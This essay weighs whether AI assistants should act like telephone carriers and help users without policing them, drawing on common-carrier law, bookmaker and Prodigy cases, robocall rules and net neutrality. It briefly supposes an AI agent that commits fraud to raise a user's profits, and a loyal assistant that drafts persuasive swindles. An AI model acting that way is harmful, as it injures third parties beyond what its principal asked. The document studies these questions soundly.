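# Are AI assistants like telephone companies or neutral tools? The case for not policing what users do

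## What the comparison claims

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks, and some users want help with something harmful. One view is that assistants should help them anyway and leave misuse to the law and the market, as telephone companies and the makers of ordinary tools do. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently been the White House's AI and crypto czar, made a similar comparison in a podcast interview with Politico in May 2026. He argued that AI companies should not take the blame when a criminal uses their technology, just as Microsoft is not liable when a money launderer uses Excel. De Vynck, in *Who takes responsibility for AI?*, a Washington Post article of July 2026, paraphrases the Excel point and quotes Sacks's reason, which was that he did not think a developer was "in a position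 to know exactly how their product is being used".

Sacks used the Excel comparison to make a point about blame, not to argue that AI companies may do without safeguards. In September 2026 he said it was the developers' job to make their technology safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He wants market pressure and product liability (a company's responsibility for harm caused by its defective product) to discipline AI companies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He opposes an approval regime. Anyone arguing for an assistant that polices nobody would need the Excel comparison to support a much broader conclusion than the one Sacks drew.

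### Assistants, agents and loyalty

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define an AI assistant as an artificial agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with what the user expects. In their example, a user asks for a restaurant table in the evening. The assistant asks about cuisine and location, checks the user's calendar for conflicts, searches the web, goes over the options with the user, and fills in the restaurant's booking form. It works out these steps for itself, unlike a calculator or a translation program, which performs its task in a predetermined way.

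Many assistants in daily use do less than this and simply answer a question. People use "assistant" for both kinds of system, but an "AI agent" plans and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal that its user sets. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for systems that perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Planning matters more than skill for a comparison with Excel, because even a clumsy agent takes steps that its user never spelled out.

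Gabriel and colleagues deliberately put no moral condition in their definition of "assistant." An assistant that helps a forger is still an assistant, so we can't infer from the word whether it should refuse him.

The idea of loyalty comes from agency law, the law of people who act for others. A human agent owes a duty of loyalty to the principal, the person they act for. Part of this duty, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), is that the agent may not exploit gaps or ambiguities in the instructions to benefit itself or a third party without the principal's consent. The paper finds only limited evidence that current AI agents pursue interests of their own. They can still fail the user, for example by using confidential information to produce personalised marketing or to train new models that the user never asked for. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that the usual aims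 of training a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless do not address conflicts of interest between the AI company and the user, and it looks to the duty of loyalty to fill that gap.

Loyalty of this kind is attractive, and few users would want an assistant that secretly works for somebody else. But a *purely* loyal assistant also advances its user's goals without weighing harm to others, which it leaves to law and markets. Someone might want an assistant that never betrays its user to the company that made it, but not want one that will defraud a stranger on the user's orders.

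*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes training AI agents to be loyal except where their actions violate the law. It describes loyalty as maximising the principal's benefit above all else, and it treats an agent as disloyal when the developer's own idea of harmlessness reduces the user's benefit. The same legal exception applies to human agents. An accountant who falsifies the books on a client's instructions cannot use loyalty as a defence. Writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, O'Keefe and others call agents "AI henchmen" if they are loyal but have no built-in commitment to obeying the law.

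Refusing too much is also a fault. Gabriel and colleagues count an assistant as misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense, for example by letting the user dominate others, or society at the user's expense, by unduly limiting the user's freedom. A defender of pure loyalty can fully accept the second worry, but she has to deny that the assistant is the right place to guard against harm to others.

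### Policing, and who takes the blame

Both the provider and the model can police what users do. The provider, the company that offers the assistant, can write rules about permitted uses, monitor users, and cut off those who break the rules. The model can refuse a request during a conversation. A refusal does not require a person to read the conversation or keep a record of it, so someone who cares mainly about privacy might accept refusals but object to monitoring. Someone who cares mainly about getting the work done might object to refusals instead.

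Microsoft, which makes Excel, has rules of this sort for AI. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, records that Microsoft prohibits certain AI applications across its platforms, including some that manipulate individuals. Prohibiting a use does not prove that a company can see who breaks the rule, but AI companies sometimes do see. The Capitol Forum's opinion piece *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* recounts an episode in which alarmed OpenAI staff recommended that the company intervene, and the company decided not to. If the account is right, lack of knowledge was not what kept OpenAI from acting, so Sacks's reason does not cover that case.

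The comparison with Excel can support either of two conclusions, and people often run them together:

- The provider should not be liable for what its users do.
- The assistant should not refuse requests, and the provider should not monitor users.

Police officials said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to research explosives and possible targets, Fortune (2025) reported. If a court ruled that OpenAI owed no damages for the explosion, that would settle the company's liability but not whether ChatGPT should answer the next person who asks for help choosing a target.

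Allowing a company not to police its users doesn't imply that it should be exempt from liability, either. A legislature could let companies sell assistants that never refuse anything and make them pay for the damage. Gabriel Weil of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wants the law to place AI liability ultimately on the technology's designers because, he told De Vynck, they would then have all the incentives they need to reduce risk. A company facing that liability might police its users or buy insurance.

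The two conclusions can still share a reason. If a provider cannot know what its users are doing, blaming it is unfair and asking it to monitor them is futile. But if the only reason to spare the provider is that somebody else committed the crime, the case against refusing is much weaker, because a person who is not to blame for a crime can still decline to help with it.

The kind of blame at issue is secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for inducing, aiding or contributing to someone else's wrong. A driver who waits outside a bank knowing that his passenger is robbing it shares in the robbery, but a taxi driver who picks up the same passenger and suspects nothing does not. The driver's knowledge matters because criminal law generally requires a culpable mental state as well as a wrongful act, as *Artificial Guilt?*, Mondaq's guide for practitioners, explains. For secondary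 criminal liability, prosecutors generally have to prove specific intent to further or commit the crime, and Just Security observes that generative AI's versatility and many legitimate uses make this difficult. Sacks's argument is strong on this point, because a company that sells a general assistant to hundreds of millions of people does not usually intend any particular fraud.

De Vynck reports that in April 2026 Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University on where and when to attack. OpenAI defended itself much as a toolmaker might, saying that ChatGPT had given factual responses, that the same information was widely available online, and that ChatGPT had not encouraged any crime.

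Other lawsuits fall outside the comparison. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life after weeks of long conversations with ChatGPT, is suing OpenAI. The company says that he circumvented its safeguards and that ChatGPT directed him to a crisis line 74 times. The case has no counterpart to the money launderer who uses Excel, because the user was the person harmed and the family's complaint concerns how the product itself behaved.

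Secondary liability also requires a wrong by someone else, which can be hard to find when an AI agent acted. In Weil's example, a business owner tells an AI agent to increase her company's profits, and the agent commits fraud, which she did not ask for. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that it is unclear how an AI agent could break the law at all, because the law imposes duties on persons and the agent is not a legal person. The gap matters in practice because the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, while experts warn that American law may not cover agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

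### Neutral about what?

People who defend the comparison often call the assistant they want "neutral". The word can stand for three separate commitments.

Neutrality among customers means serving rivals on the same terms, as a telephone company does when it connects two competing taxi firms.

Sacks has also asked for neutrality about viewpoints, which means treating opinions alike. Nonzero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* describes a study in which researchers had six language models "vote" on the policy platforms of candidates in real elections, with the candidates' names removed. On balance, the models' choices were to the left of the actual voters', and Sacks commented that AI "should be politically unbiased and strive for the truth".

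Neutrality about uses means not judging what customers use the service for. The United States Department of War and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, clashed over this in early 2026. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, describes the dispute in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic's contract for classified work restricted mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The department found the restrictions too onerous and sought to renegotiate. Anthropic kept those two, and the department then dropped the company as a contractor and designated Claude a supply chain risk. Anthropic had been willing to serve the department, and the dispute was about these two uses rather than anyone's opinions.

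An assistant that refuses to write a phishing email for anyone, whatever their business or politics, is neutral about customers and viewpoints but not about uses. Conversely, a provider could permit every use but charge its competitors double. The case for a purely loyal assistant depends on neutrality about uses, so a law requiring a business to treat customers equally does not by itself support that case.

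### The argument, and where it could fail

Stated in full, the argument from telephones and tools runs as follows.

1. Telephone companies and toolmakers are not answerable for their users' wrongs and need not police them.
2. This is so because of certain features of their services.
3. A purely loyal assistant has those features.
4. So the same norm applies to a purely loyal assistant.

"Telephone companies and toolmakers" is shorthand for four legal models: common carriers, which must serve all comers; internet providers, which carry other people's data; websites, which Section 230, a 1996 US statute, shields from liability for what others post; and makers of products with many lawful uses. Premise 1 is a claim about current law and settled practice. It would fail if courts regularly held such businesses responsible for their users' wrongs, or if legislatures required them to monitor their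 users. A few exceptions would only narrow it, though those exceptions might be the cases that most resemble an AI assistant.

Premise 2 is an explanation, so it fails if a rival explanation is correct. Perhaps legislators spared these businesses because they wanted a young industry to grow, or because the businesses accepted some burden in exchange. An AI assistant could then resemble a telephone line in every technical respect and still not merit the same treatment. Sacks suggests that the crucial feature is that the developer does not know how customers use the product. Other candidates are that the service adds nothing of its own to what the user sends, and that the user alone decides how to use it.

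Premise 3 fails if the assistant lacks even one necessary feature. Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, recounts a German case that Google lost on an argument of this form. Two publishers sued because Google's AI summaries falsely called their companies scams, and Google answered that its AI merely conveys what other people have written, as search results do. The court held Google liable, partly because the summary contained new information that could only have come from the program. Google plans to appeal, and the case bears on only one feature because it concerned false statements, not a user's crime. In an American case, the chatbot company Character Technologies took the opposite position and claimed free-speech protection for its chatbot's output, also without success. Boyd accuses the industry of choosing whichever description suits it. The charge of inconsistency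 doesn't apply to either company, since they are separate companies that made their claims in different countries. But a defender of premise 3 has to choose between the two descriptions, because an assistant whose output is the company's own protected speech is a poor match for a telephone line.

The word "loyal" raises a further difficulty. A telephone network carries the swindler's voice and the victim's equally well, whatever either of them wants, whereas a purely loyal assistant takes the swindler's side. It looks for the wording most likely to persuade the victim, because that advances its user's goal.

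The step to 4 can fail even if everything before it is true. An assistant might share all the features that excuse a telephone company but have an additional one, such as the ability to carry out a plan by itself, that calls for a different rule. Also, the norm in premise 1, that these businesses *need not* police their users, is only a permission. Applied to AI providers, it would leave them free to choose whether their assistants ever refuse requests. Anyone who thinks that assistants *should not* refuse needs another argument, about what users lose when assistants refuse.

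## Common carriers: the telephone company's duty to serve and its freedom from blame

Of the four kinds of business in the argument, only common carriers have a legal duty not to turn customers away. A website or a software maker may police its users, but a telephone company that cuts somebody off without good reason breaks the law. If an AI assistant were like a telephone line, its defender could therefore argue that the company has a duty to serve users, not just that it is allowed to leave them unpoliced.

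### Where the duty came from

English judges imposed a duty to serve on innkeepers, ferrymen and people who carried goods for hire centuries before the telephone. An innkeeper with a free room had to take in any traveller who could pay. A carrier could refuse goods because his wagon was full, but not because he disliked their owner. In his 1701 dissent in *Lane v. Cotton*, a case about the post office, Chief Justice John Holt stated the general rule that anyone who takes up a public employment must serve the public as far as that employment extends.

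This duty applied only to a business that *held itself out* to the public, meaning that it offered its service to anyone who came. A farmer who took a neighbour's corn to market as a favour didn't have to take the next neighbour's, but a man who advertised a weekly wagon to London had a duty to serve whoever asked.

The freedom from blame that matters here covers only what customers mean to do with the service. A carrier still usually had to pay for goods that disappeared on the road, even if he had taken every care, unless an act of God or an enemy army had caused the loss.

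American judges and legislators applied the duty to railways and then, with some hesitation, to telegraphs. In a case about a message that had gone wrong, one judge called it "delusive and dangerous" to apply carrier law to telegraph companies without qualification, though Scientific American's *Decision in a Telegraphic Case* politely disagreed. The duty to serve spread anyway. In *Bryant v. Western Union Tel*, in 1883, a federal judge stated as settled law that those who carry for the public may not discriminate unjustly in whom they carry or what they charge. In *Nye v. Western Union Tel*, the judge extended carriers' duties to the telegraph because everyone may need it. Most states had by then passed statutes to the same effect, and in 1896, in *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. James*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Georgia statute that set a $100 penalty for failing to accept and deliver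 a paid message.

Congress included the duty to serve in the Communications Act of 1934, which still governs telephone companies. Title II of the act requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request, to keep its charges and practices "just and reasonable", and not to discriminate unreasonably between customers. Terms can still differ within reason. A carrier can charge more for more lines, and can disconnect people who don't pay or whose equipment harms the network. The dispute over net neutrality was largely about whether Title II should cover internet providers.

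The act's own definition of a common carrier is circular, since it amounts to "anyone engaged as a common carrier for hire". Courts have had to fall back on the older idea of holding out. In two cases that state utility regulators brought in the 1970s, the federal appeals court in Washington settled on two requirements:

- The business offers to serve all potential users alike, and does not decide case by case whether to deal with someone and on what terms.
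- Customers use the service to send messages of their own design and choosing.

This definition does not mention crime. The duty mainly requires a carrier to be neutral among customers. Judges had to decide separately whether a carrier also had to be neutral about how customers used the service, and they did so mostly in gambling cases.

### The bookmakers

Off-track bookmaking was illegal in nearly every American state in the first half of the twentieth century, and it depended on wire communications. Bookmakers needed odds, late withdrawals and results almost at once, or a customer who already knew the winner could bet on a finished race. *The Suppression of Bookie Gambling* (Bachelder, 1949) describes a national news service that sent bookmakers this information from the track in about a minute and a half, for about $100 a week. By 1935 its predecessor, Nationwide News Service, had leased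 wires at 29 racetracks and direct service to 223 cities, according to *Wire Communications Utilities and Bookmaking* (Hagan, 1951). Only three news agencies and the radio company RCA were bigger customers of AT&T, the national telephone company.

Prosecutors went after the bookmakers, but they also wanted the telegraph and telephone companies to cut them off, and sometimes charged the companies too. The statement that common carriers "are not the censors of public or private morals" comes from one of those prosecutions, *Commonwealth v. Western Union*, which Kentucky's highest court decided in 1901. Western Union had supplied wires to a gambling house in Louisville. The court agreed that the indictment should fail. It reasoned that sending the information was not wrong in itself, and that the recipients who broke the law had committed the offence. Otherwise Western Union would be equally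 guilty whenever it sent news of a prizefight to a newspaper, since people bet on prizefights too.

Georgia's judges had taken a similar view in 1891. In *Gray v. Western Union Telegraph* they declined to introduce "moral distinctions not pertinent to the function" of a telegraph company. But they accepted that a company need not supply market prices to a "bucket shop", where customers bet on price movements without buying anything.

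The case that repeated the Kentucky phrase most forcefully involved Russell Brophy and a partner, who published racing news in Los Angeles and had a hundred trunk lines from the telephone company. In December 1939 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general and later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote the company an angry letter asking it to cut them off immediately because they were supplying bookmakers. The company gave the partners notice, and they sued to keep their lines. Brophy swore that they had no arrangement to telephone racing news to bookmakers, and a jury later convicted him of perjury.

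The appeal court threw the conviction out. A false statement is perjury only if it is material to the case, and White (1942), in *People v. Brophy*, writing for the majority, concluded that this one was not, because Brophy was entitled to his telephones whether or not bookmakers were listening. White had several reasons:

- Warren had no authority to order a disconnection. Only the state's railroad commission could regulate telephone companies.
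- Sending racing news was not a crime. Taking bets on the strength of it was.
- A telephone company could not refuse service because it believed that the people receiving the information might break the law, any more than a railway could refuse a passenger because it believed he was going to a bookmaker.
- If Brophy's dealings with bookmakers did matter, the company would have to investigate every application for a telephone.

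The last reason applies most widely beyond gambling, because a company that had to answer for its customers' purposes would also gain a policeman's power over them. The ruling was narrower than the phrase about censors suggests. A commission rule let the telephone company disconnect anyone who used the service illegally, and White quoted the rule without objecting to it. Brophy also supplied only the news while other people took the bets, which put him in a different position from someone who takes bets over his own telephone.

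### The courts that ruled the other way

Kentucky's judges did not apply the rule consistently. In 1887 they had let Western Union refuse service to a bucket shop. A few years after the "censors" decision, they upheld a Louisville ordinance against knowingly supplying messages to betting rooms. Judge O'Rear, in *City of Louisville v. Wehmhoff*, called a carrier that knew its messages were solely for illegal betting "essentially a partner in that offense", with the tolls as its share of the profits. The ordinance mattered because the court in the "censors" case had found no law that Western Union had broken. If a carrier's freedom from blame depends on whether a law forbids the service, a legislature or a city council can take it away.

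According to Hagan, Pennsylvania's utilities commission insisted in 1940 on treating the track, the racing sheet, the telephone and the bookmaker as one scheme, rather than judging the telephone call apart from the bet.

In 1949, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., accepted that a person of bad character has a right to a telephone, and that a railway may not refuse a passenger merely because he has a criminal record. But if the railway knows that a passenger is travelling to commit a robbery, the judge said, it may put him off the train and should. He applied the same rule to a telephone company whose customer used the line for illegal gambling, although the company had to show that this was more likely than not. White also reasoned from the example of a train passenger but reached the opposite result. He and the judge disagreed about whether a carrier that knows what its customer is doing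 must act on it.

Most courts sided with the judge in Washington. Bachelder reports that the fear of turning carriers into censors was not the general view, and lists ten states, and possibly an eleventh, where telephone companies cut off customers when the police told them of illegal use. AT&T's published terms of service allowed it to do this on the word of any law enforcement agency. Western Union had a similar clause, and Denman (1949), in *McBride v. Western Union Tel. Co*, enforced it against a man who sold racing news. The court assumed that his own business was lawful. Written notice from California officials that bookmakers were using the receiving end of the wire was enough, and the officials did not have to supply their evidence.

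Such arrangements could harm customers. According to Hagan, the police usually wrote to the company, the company removed the telephone, and the customer got it back only with police approval or a court order. The Massachusetts regulator told one convicted bookmaker that he would have to satisfy the police commissioner that he had "mended his ways" before he could have a telephone. In Cincinnati, where officers were pulling telephones off walls, a judge called the practice "police government pure and simple". New York's highest court ruled in 1947 that the company could take advice from the police but had to make the decision itself. New York judges also restored service to customers who had been acquitted, and in one case to a subscriber of forty years whose employee was accused of taking bets.

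California went through most of these positions in turn. In 1948, six years after *Brophy*, the state's regulator declared that telephone and telegraph companies had a "positive duty" to be vigilant against bookmaking on their lines. Customers complained, and in one case before the California Public Utilities Commission (1956), the subscribers denied using their telephones to break the law, while the company answered that it had reasonable cause to believe they had. Edgar Sokol later attacked the 1948 order as unconstitutional from the start, in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Edgar J. Sokol vs. The Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1965). He won in the state's supreme court in 1966. From then on, the police had to convince an impartial official that they had probable cause before a company cut anyone off, and the customer had to get a prompt chance to challenge the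 decision.

So the bookmaker cases suggest that a carrier did not have to look for crime, but they are weak evidence that carriers ignored what customers did with the telephone. Once somebody else had found a crime, the argument was mostly about how much proof the carrier needed.

### Email and the imposter

The courts later applied this reasoning to a business that was not a common carrier. Somebody opened accounts with Prodigy, an early internet service, in the name of Alexander Lunney, a teenage Boy Scout. The imposter posted two vulgar messages on a Prodigy bulletin board and sent a threatening, profane email to a third person, according to Rosenblatt's opinion for New York's highest court. Lunney sued Prodigy for defamation.

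New York's original rule, which seemed to count against Prodigy, held that anyone who supplied the means of circulating a libel was guilty of helping to publish it if they knew or had reason to believe the means would be used that way. Mirmira (2000), in *Lunney v. Prodigy Services Co*, points out that a literal reading could make IBM liable for selling typewriters to a scandal sheet. Later judges required some editorial or other participation in spreading the statement. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone* (1974), they cleared a telephone company whose customer had rented equipment that played recorded accusations to anyone who dialled in, because the caller and the customer communicated directly and the company took no part.

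The Lunney court applied *Anderson* to email in 1999. It compared Prodigy, in sending a message, to a telephone company, which nobody wants or expects to "superintend the content of its subscribers' conversations". Prodigy was legally free to block messages, unlike a carrier with a duty to transmit them, but the judges did not think this freedom should make it liable. They also held that Prodigy was not liable for the bulletin board posts, because it had not exercised editorial control over them, and did not decide whether a service that did would be liable.

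*Lunney* is more useful to a defender of neutral AI than the bookmaker cases because it shows that a company can be free from blame without having a duty to serve. But the court based its decision on Prodigy's lack of participation, so the case helps an AI provider only to the extent that its assistant takes no part in producing what the user sends. The case also concerned defamation, not a crime.

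Leaving the matter to the law did Lunney little good. Mirmira uses his case to show that when a service has no reason to keep proper records of who its users are, the victim cannot sue the person who wronged him because nobody knows who that person is.

### Duties that carriers already had

In 1961 Congress required carriers nationwide to cut off gamblers. Under 18 U.S.C. 1084(d), a carrier must stop serving a customer when a federal, state or local law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that the customer is using the line, or will use it, to send or receive illegal gambling information across state lines. The carrier must first give the customer reasonable notice. It isn't liable for damages for complying, and the customer can go to court to keep the line or get it back. The carrier acts on the agency's notice rather than its own judgment, much as Western Union did in *McBride*.

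Some states had already gone further. A 1949 Florida statute, which Justice Terrell quotes in a case about it, prohibited utilities from knowingly supplying private wires for gambling, whether or not an official had written to them.

Federal law also limits what a carrier can learn by listening to calls. When Prohibition agents tapped the lines of suspected bootleggers in the 1920s, the telephone companies sided with the defendants in the Supreme Court, in the Pacific Telephone and Telegraph Company's *Brief of Counsel, Amici Curiae*. The defendants lost, but Congress later restricted wiretapping by private companies as well as by the government. Under 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(a)(i), a carrier's employees may listen to a call only as a normal part of their job, and only when necessary to provide the service or protect the company's rights or property. A company that offers telephone service to the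 public may not monitor calls at random, except for mechanical or quality checks.

Sacks argued for sparing AI developers because they can't know exactly how people use their products. A telephone company doesn't know what its callers say partly because the law bars it from listening in. An AI provider is in a different position because users address their requests to its own system, which has to process the words to answer them. The provider might still promise not to keep those words or let its staff read them, and there are good privacy reasons to do so, but the rule against listening in on a call between two other people doesn't require that promise.

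### What happened when callers automated

For most of the telephone's history, a swindler who wanted to reach a thousand people had to make a thousand calls. Automatic dialling and recorded messages removed much of that labour, and internet calling brought the price below a cent a call. Software also let callers "spoof" the number shown on the recipient's screen, so a call from abroad could appear to be local.

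Congress began by regulating the callers. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricted automated and recorded calls made without the recipient's consent, and a national do-not-call list followed in 2003. Neither measure kept up with the callers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, fined a Florida man, Adrian Abramovich, $120 million after finding that he had made more than 96 million spoofed calls in three months of 2016. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208 million in robocall fines since 2015 and had collected $6,790.

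The carriers' duty to serve was an obstacle, because the FCC had long taken it to mean that carriers generally may not block calls. The commission relaxed this rule in stages. In 2015 it confirmed that carriers could offer blocking to customers who asked for it. In 2017 it let them block calls from numbers that could not be genuine, such as unassigned numbers. In 2019 it let them block suspicious calls by default, as long as customers could opt out. In 2018 it had also ruled that text messaging was not common carriage, partly so that mobile companies could keep filtering spam.

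The TRACED Act, which became law at the end of 2019, went beyond permission and directed the FCC to require carriers to authenticate caller numbers. The carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature, and the receiving carrier checks it. The signature includes a grade for how much the first carrier knows about the call. The top grade, A, means the carrier knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number, and C means it knows only where the call entered its network. Large carriers had to do this on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021.

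Further duties followed, and by the end of 2025 the FCC's rules required carriers to:

- take effective measures to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, which includes knowing who the customers are;
- file a plan against illegal robocalls in a public database, and refuse traffic from carriers that are not in it;
- answer within 24 hours when investigators ask where a suspicious call came from;
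- block calls from numbers that should never make any, such as a bank's incoming-only helpline;
- block illegal traffic once the FCC has notified them of it.

In August 2025 the commission removed more than 1,200 companies from the database, which cut them off from the rest of the network.

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. The displayed number belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged the calls, and the FCC fined him $6 million. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, had vouched for them with the top caller ID grade without verifying that the caller had the right to use the number.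 In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay a $1 million penalty for this failure and to check its customers and their numbers properly. The FCC did not accuse Lingo of intending to mislead voters.

The results so far are mixed. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received about 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019 and 52.8 billion in 2024, although its count includes lawful ones such as pharmacy reminders. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, received less than half as many complaints about unwanted calls in 2024 as in 2021. Blocking may explain part of that drop, since people don't complain about calls that never reach them.

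Sparing carriers from policing did little harm as long as each call took the caller some effort. Once callers automated their calls, punishing them one at a time stopped working, and the government turned to the companies carrying the calls, which were fewer and easier to find. An AI assistant that can write and send a million individual messages for one user also removes the limit that effort imposed, and it can tailor each message to its victim. A defender of the purely loyal assistant needs some reason to expect law enforcement to keep up this time.

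She could reply that the robocall rules mostly leave the content of calls alone. Carriers identify customers, check numbers, trace calls and look for unusual calling patterns, and none of this requires an employee to listen to what anyone says. An AI provider could similarly verify its heavy users, limit volumes and keep records that investigators can obtain, while letting the assistant answer every request. That would answer Mirmira's complaint about Prodigy and help considerably against mass fraud. But it would do much less about a single request that is dangerous in itself, such as one for help in making a weapon, because the provider can't identify such a request unless a person or a program reads it. It would also mean giving up the claim that the provider need not police its users at all.

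### Are AI providers common carriers?

AI companies do not now qualify as common carriers under the older test. Their usage policies prohibit many applications, including some legal ones. They also choose their customers. Anthropic's contract with the Department of War had its own restrictions, and an attempt to renegotiate it failed. Carriers may not bargain case by case like this. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding software company. OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. A telephone company that treated its rivals this way would face legal trouble under Title II.

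AT&T prohibited unlawful uses and was still a common carrier, so a usage policy does not by itself rule out carrier status for an AI company. The company could ban fraud and still offer its service to everyone else. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Claude already resemble a carrier in one respect, because almost any adult in a supported country can sign up on standard terms. But unlike a carrier, their makers reserve the right to refuse lawful uses too, and they exercise it.

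AI companies could stop holding themselves out as serving everyone, since that depends on what a business chooses to offer, and some people want legislatures to impose the duty to serve regardless. The requirement that customers send messages of their own design and choosing is harder to meet. A user who dictates a letter and has the assistant forward it easily satisfies this requirement. A user who asks for a persuasive letter to an elderly stranger has chosen the purpose, but the assistant designs the message.

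## Internet providers: carrying data without reading or changing it

An internet provider does not create the messages it delivers. It moves small packets of data from one address to another in the same way, whatever they contain. If an AI provider's role in what its users do were this small, the case for not policing them would be strong. American and European law both contain a fairly exact test of how small that role must be.

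### Why the network does so little

The reasons for keeping the network simple came from engineering. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) set out the end-to-end argument in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argued that a network should leave a job to the computers at its ends if the job can be done completely and correctly only with the knowledge of the application running there.

Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk can misread the file, software can garble it, a processor can make an error, the network can lose or alter a packet, and either computer can crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the network errors. So the program at B should read the copy back from disk, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the file's contents) and send the checksum to A. A then compares it with the original file's checksum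 and tries again if they differ. With this check in place, a more reliable network can save time, but it isn't needed to make the copy correct.

One network at MIT checked each packet on every hop between gateway computers, and programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But the check didn't cover data while it was being copied inside a gateway. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes during this copying, about once in every million bytes. It corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

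The end-to-end argument is about correctness and efficiency. It doesn't assume that the people at the ends are honest, but it offers no way to handle them if they aren't. Clark returned to the subject in 2000 and, according to Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, recognised that many internet users by then, such as spammers, might not have others' interests at heart.

### Net neutrality

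The law professor Tim Wu turned this design principle into a policy. In *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination*, Wu (2003) argued that nobody can predict which uses of the internet will turn out best, so the companies that own the wires should not favor some over others, and should let email, the web and video compete for users on their merits.

Wu surveyed the ten largest American cable operators and the six largest providers of broadband over telephone lines, and found evidence that the companies were picking which uses to allow. Every cable operator had some ban on commercial use of a home connection, and in 2002 four of the ten limited home networks. Cox prohibited virtual private networks, which people use to reach their employer's computers securely, and AT&T Broadband prohibited Wi-Fi equipment.

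Wu's model law would have given users the right to use their connections in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Operators could restrict use only for listed reasons, which included obeying the law, protecting the network, and limiting spam, viruses and attacks on other users. Wu summed up the operators' remaining freedom as the right to "police what they own". He also warned that neutrality is "finicky", because it depends on which things one chooses to treat equally. For example, the internet's protocols treated data applications alike but served email better than live voice, which suffers from small delays.

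According to the Heritage Foundation's *Broadband Regulation*, the FCC adopted a policy statement in 2005 that consumers were entitled to reach the "lawful Internet content of their choice" and to run applications "subject to the needs of law enforcement". The statement was not binding. The commission made binding rules in 2010, but a federal appeals court struck down most of them in 2014. In 2015 the FCC classified internet providers as common carriers under Title II. It reversed that decision under the first Trump administration and restored it in April 2024.

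The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the 2024 order that August and struck it down on January 2, 2025. It held that broadband companies offer only an "information service", not a "telecommunications service", so the FCC could not impose net neutrality on them under Title II, according to the Free State Foundation's *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025). Courts had upheld the FCC's earlier reversals by deferring to its reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. State net neutrality laws stayed in effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*, and California has one. In August 2025 the advocacy groups that had defended the federal order decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

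These rules prohibited internet providers from slowing or blocking some kinds of lawful traffic in favour of others. They did not concern liability for crimes committed online. The order had not exempted providers from liability for their customers' frauds, and providers did not become liable when the Sixth Circuit struck it down. Some people now want neutrality rules for AI models, but they would need a separate argument for sparing the provider blame.

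### What the law means by a conduit

The protection from blame comes from other statutes. In the United States the most detailed is section 512(a) of the Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998. It shields a company from paying damages when customers use its network to infringe copyright, and it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. The company has to meet five conditions:

1. Somebody other than the provider started the transmission or directed it.
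2. The transmission is an automatic technical process, and the provider does not select the material.
3. The provider does not select the recipients, except as an automatic response to another person's request.
4. The provider keeps no copy that outsiders can ordinarily reach, and keeps none available to the recipients for longer than the transmission reasonably needs.
5. The content arrives without modification.

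An American provider that wants this protection has to prove that it qualifies, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Limitation on Liability for Transitory Digital Network Communications*. It does not have to monitor its service, but it does have to do a little policing, because it needs a policy for terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

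Congress worried that, without legal protection for providers, copyright suits would stifle investment in the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*. The five conditions describe who gets the protection, but Congress gave it partly to help a young industry. AI companies might ask for the same help even if they met none of the conditions, though they would then be asking for a subsidy rather than arguing that they resemble internet providers.

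The European rule is shorter and covers any kind of illegal content, not just copyright infringement. Article 4 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), in the text from the Council of the European Union, protects a "mere conduit" from liability for what it transmits if it does not start the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information. The provider may store the information automatically during transmission, but only for as long as the transmission reasonably needs. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a European law's articles, adds that the provider must be "in no way involved with the information", but allows technical manipulation during transmission as long as the information keeps its integrity.

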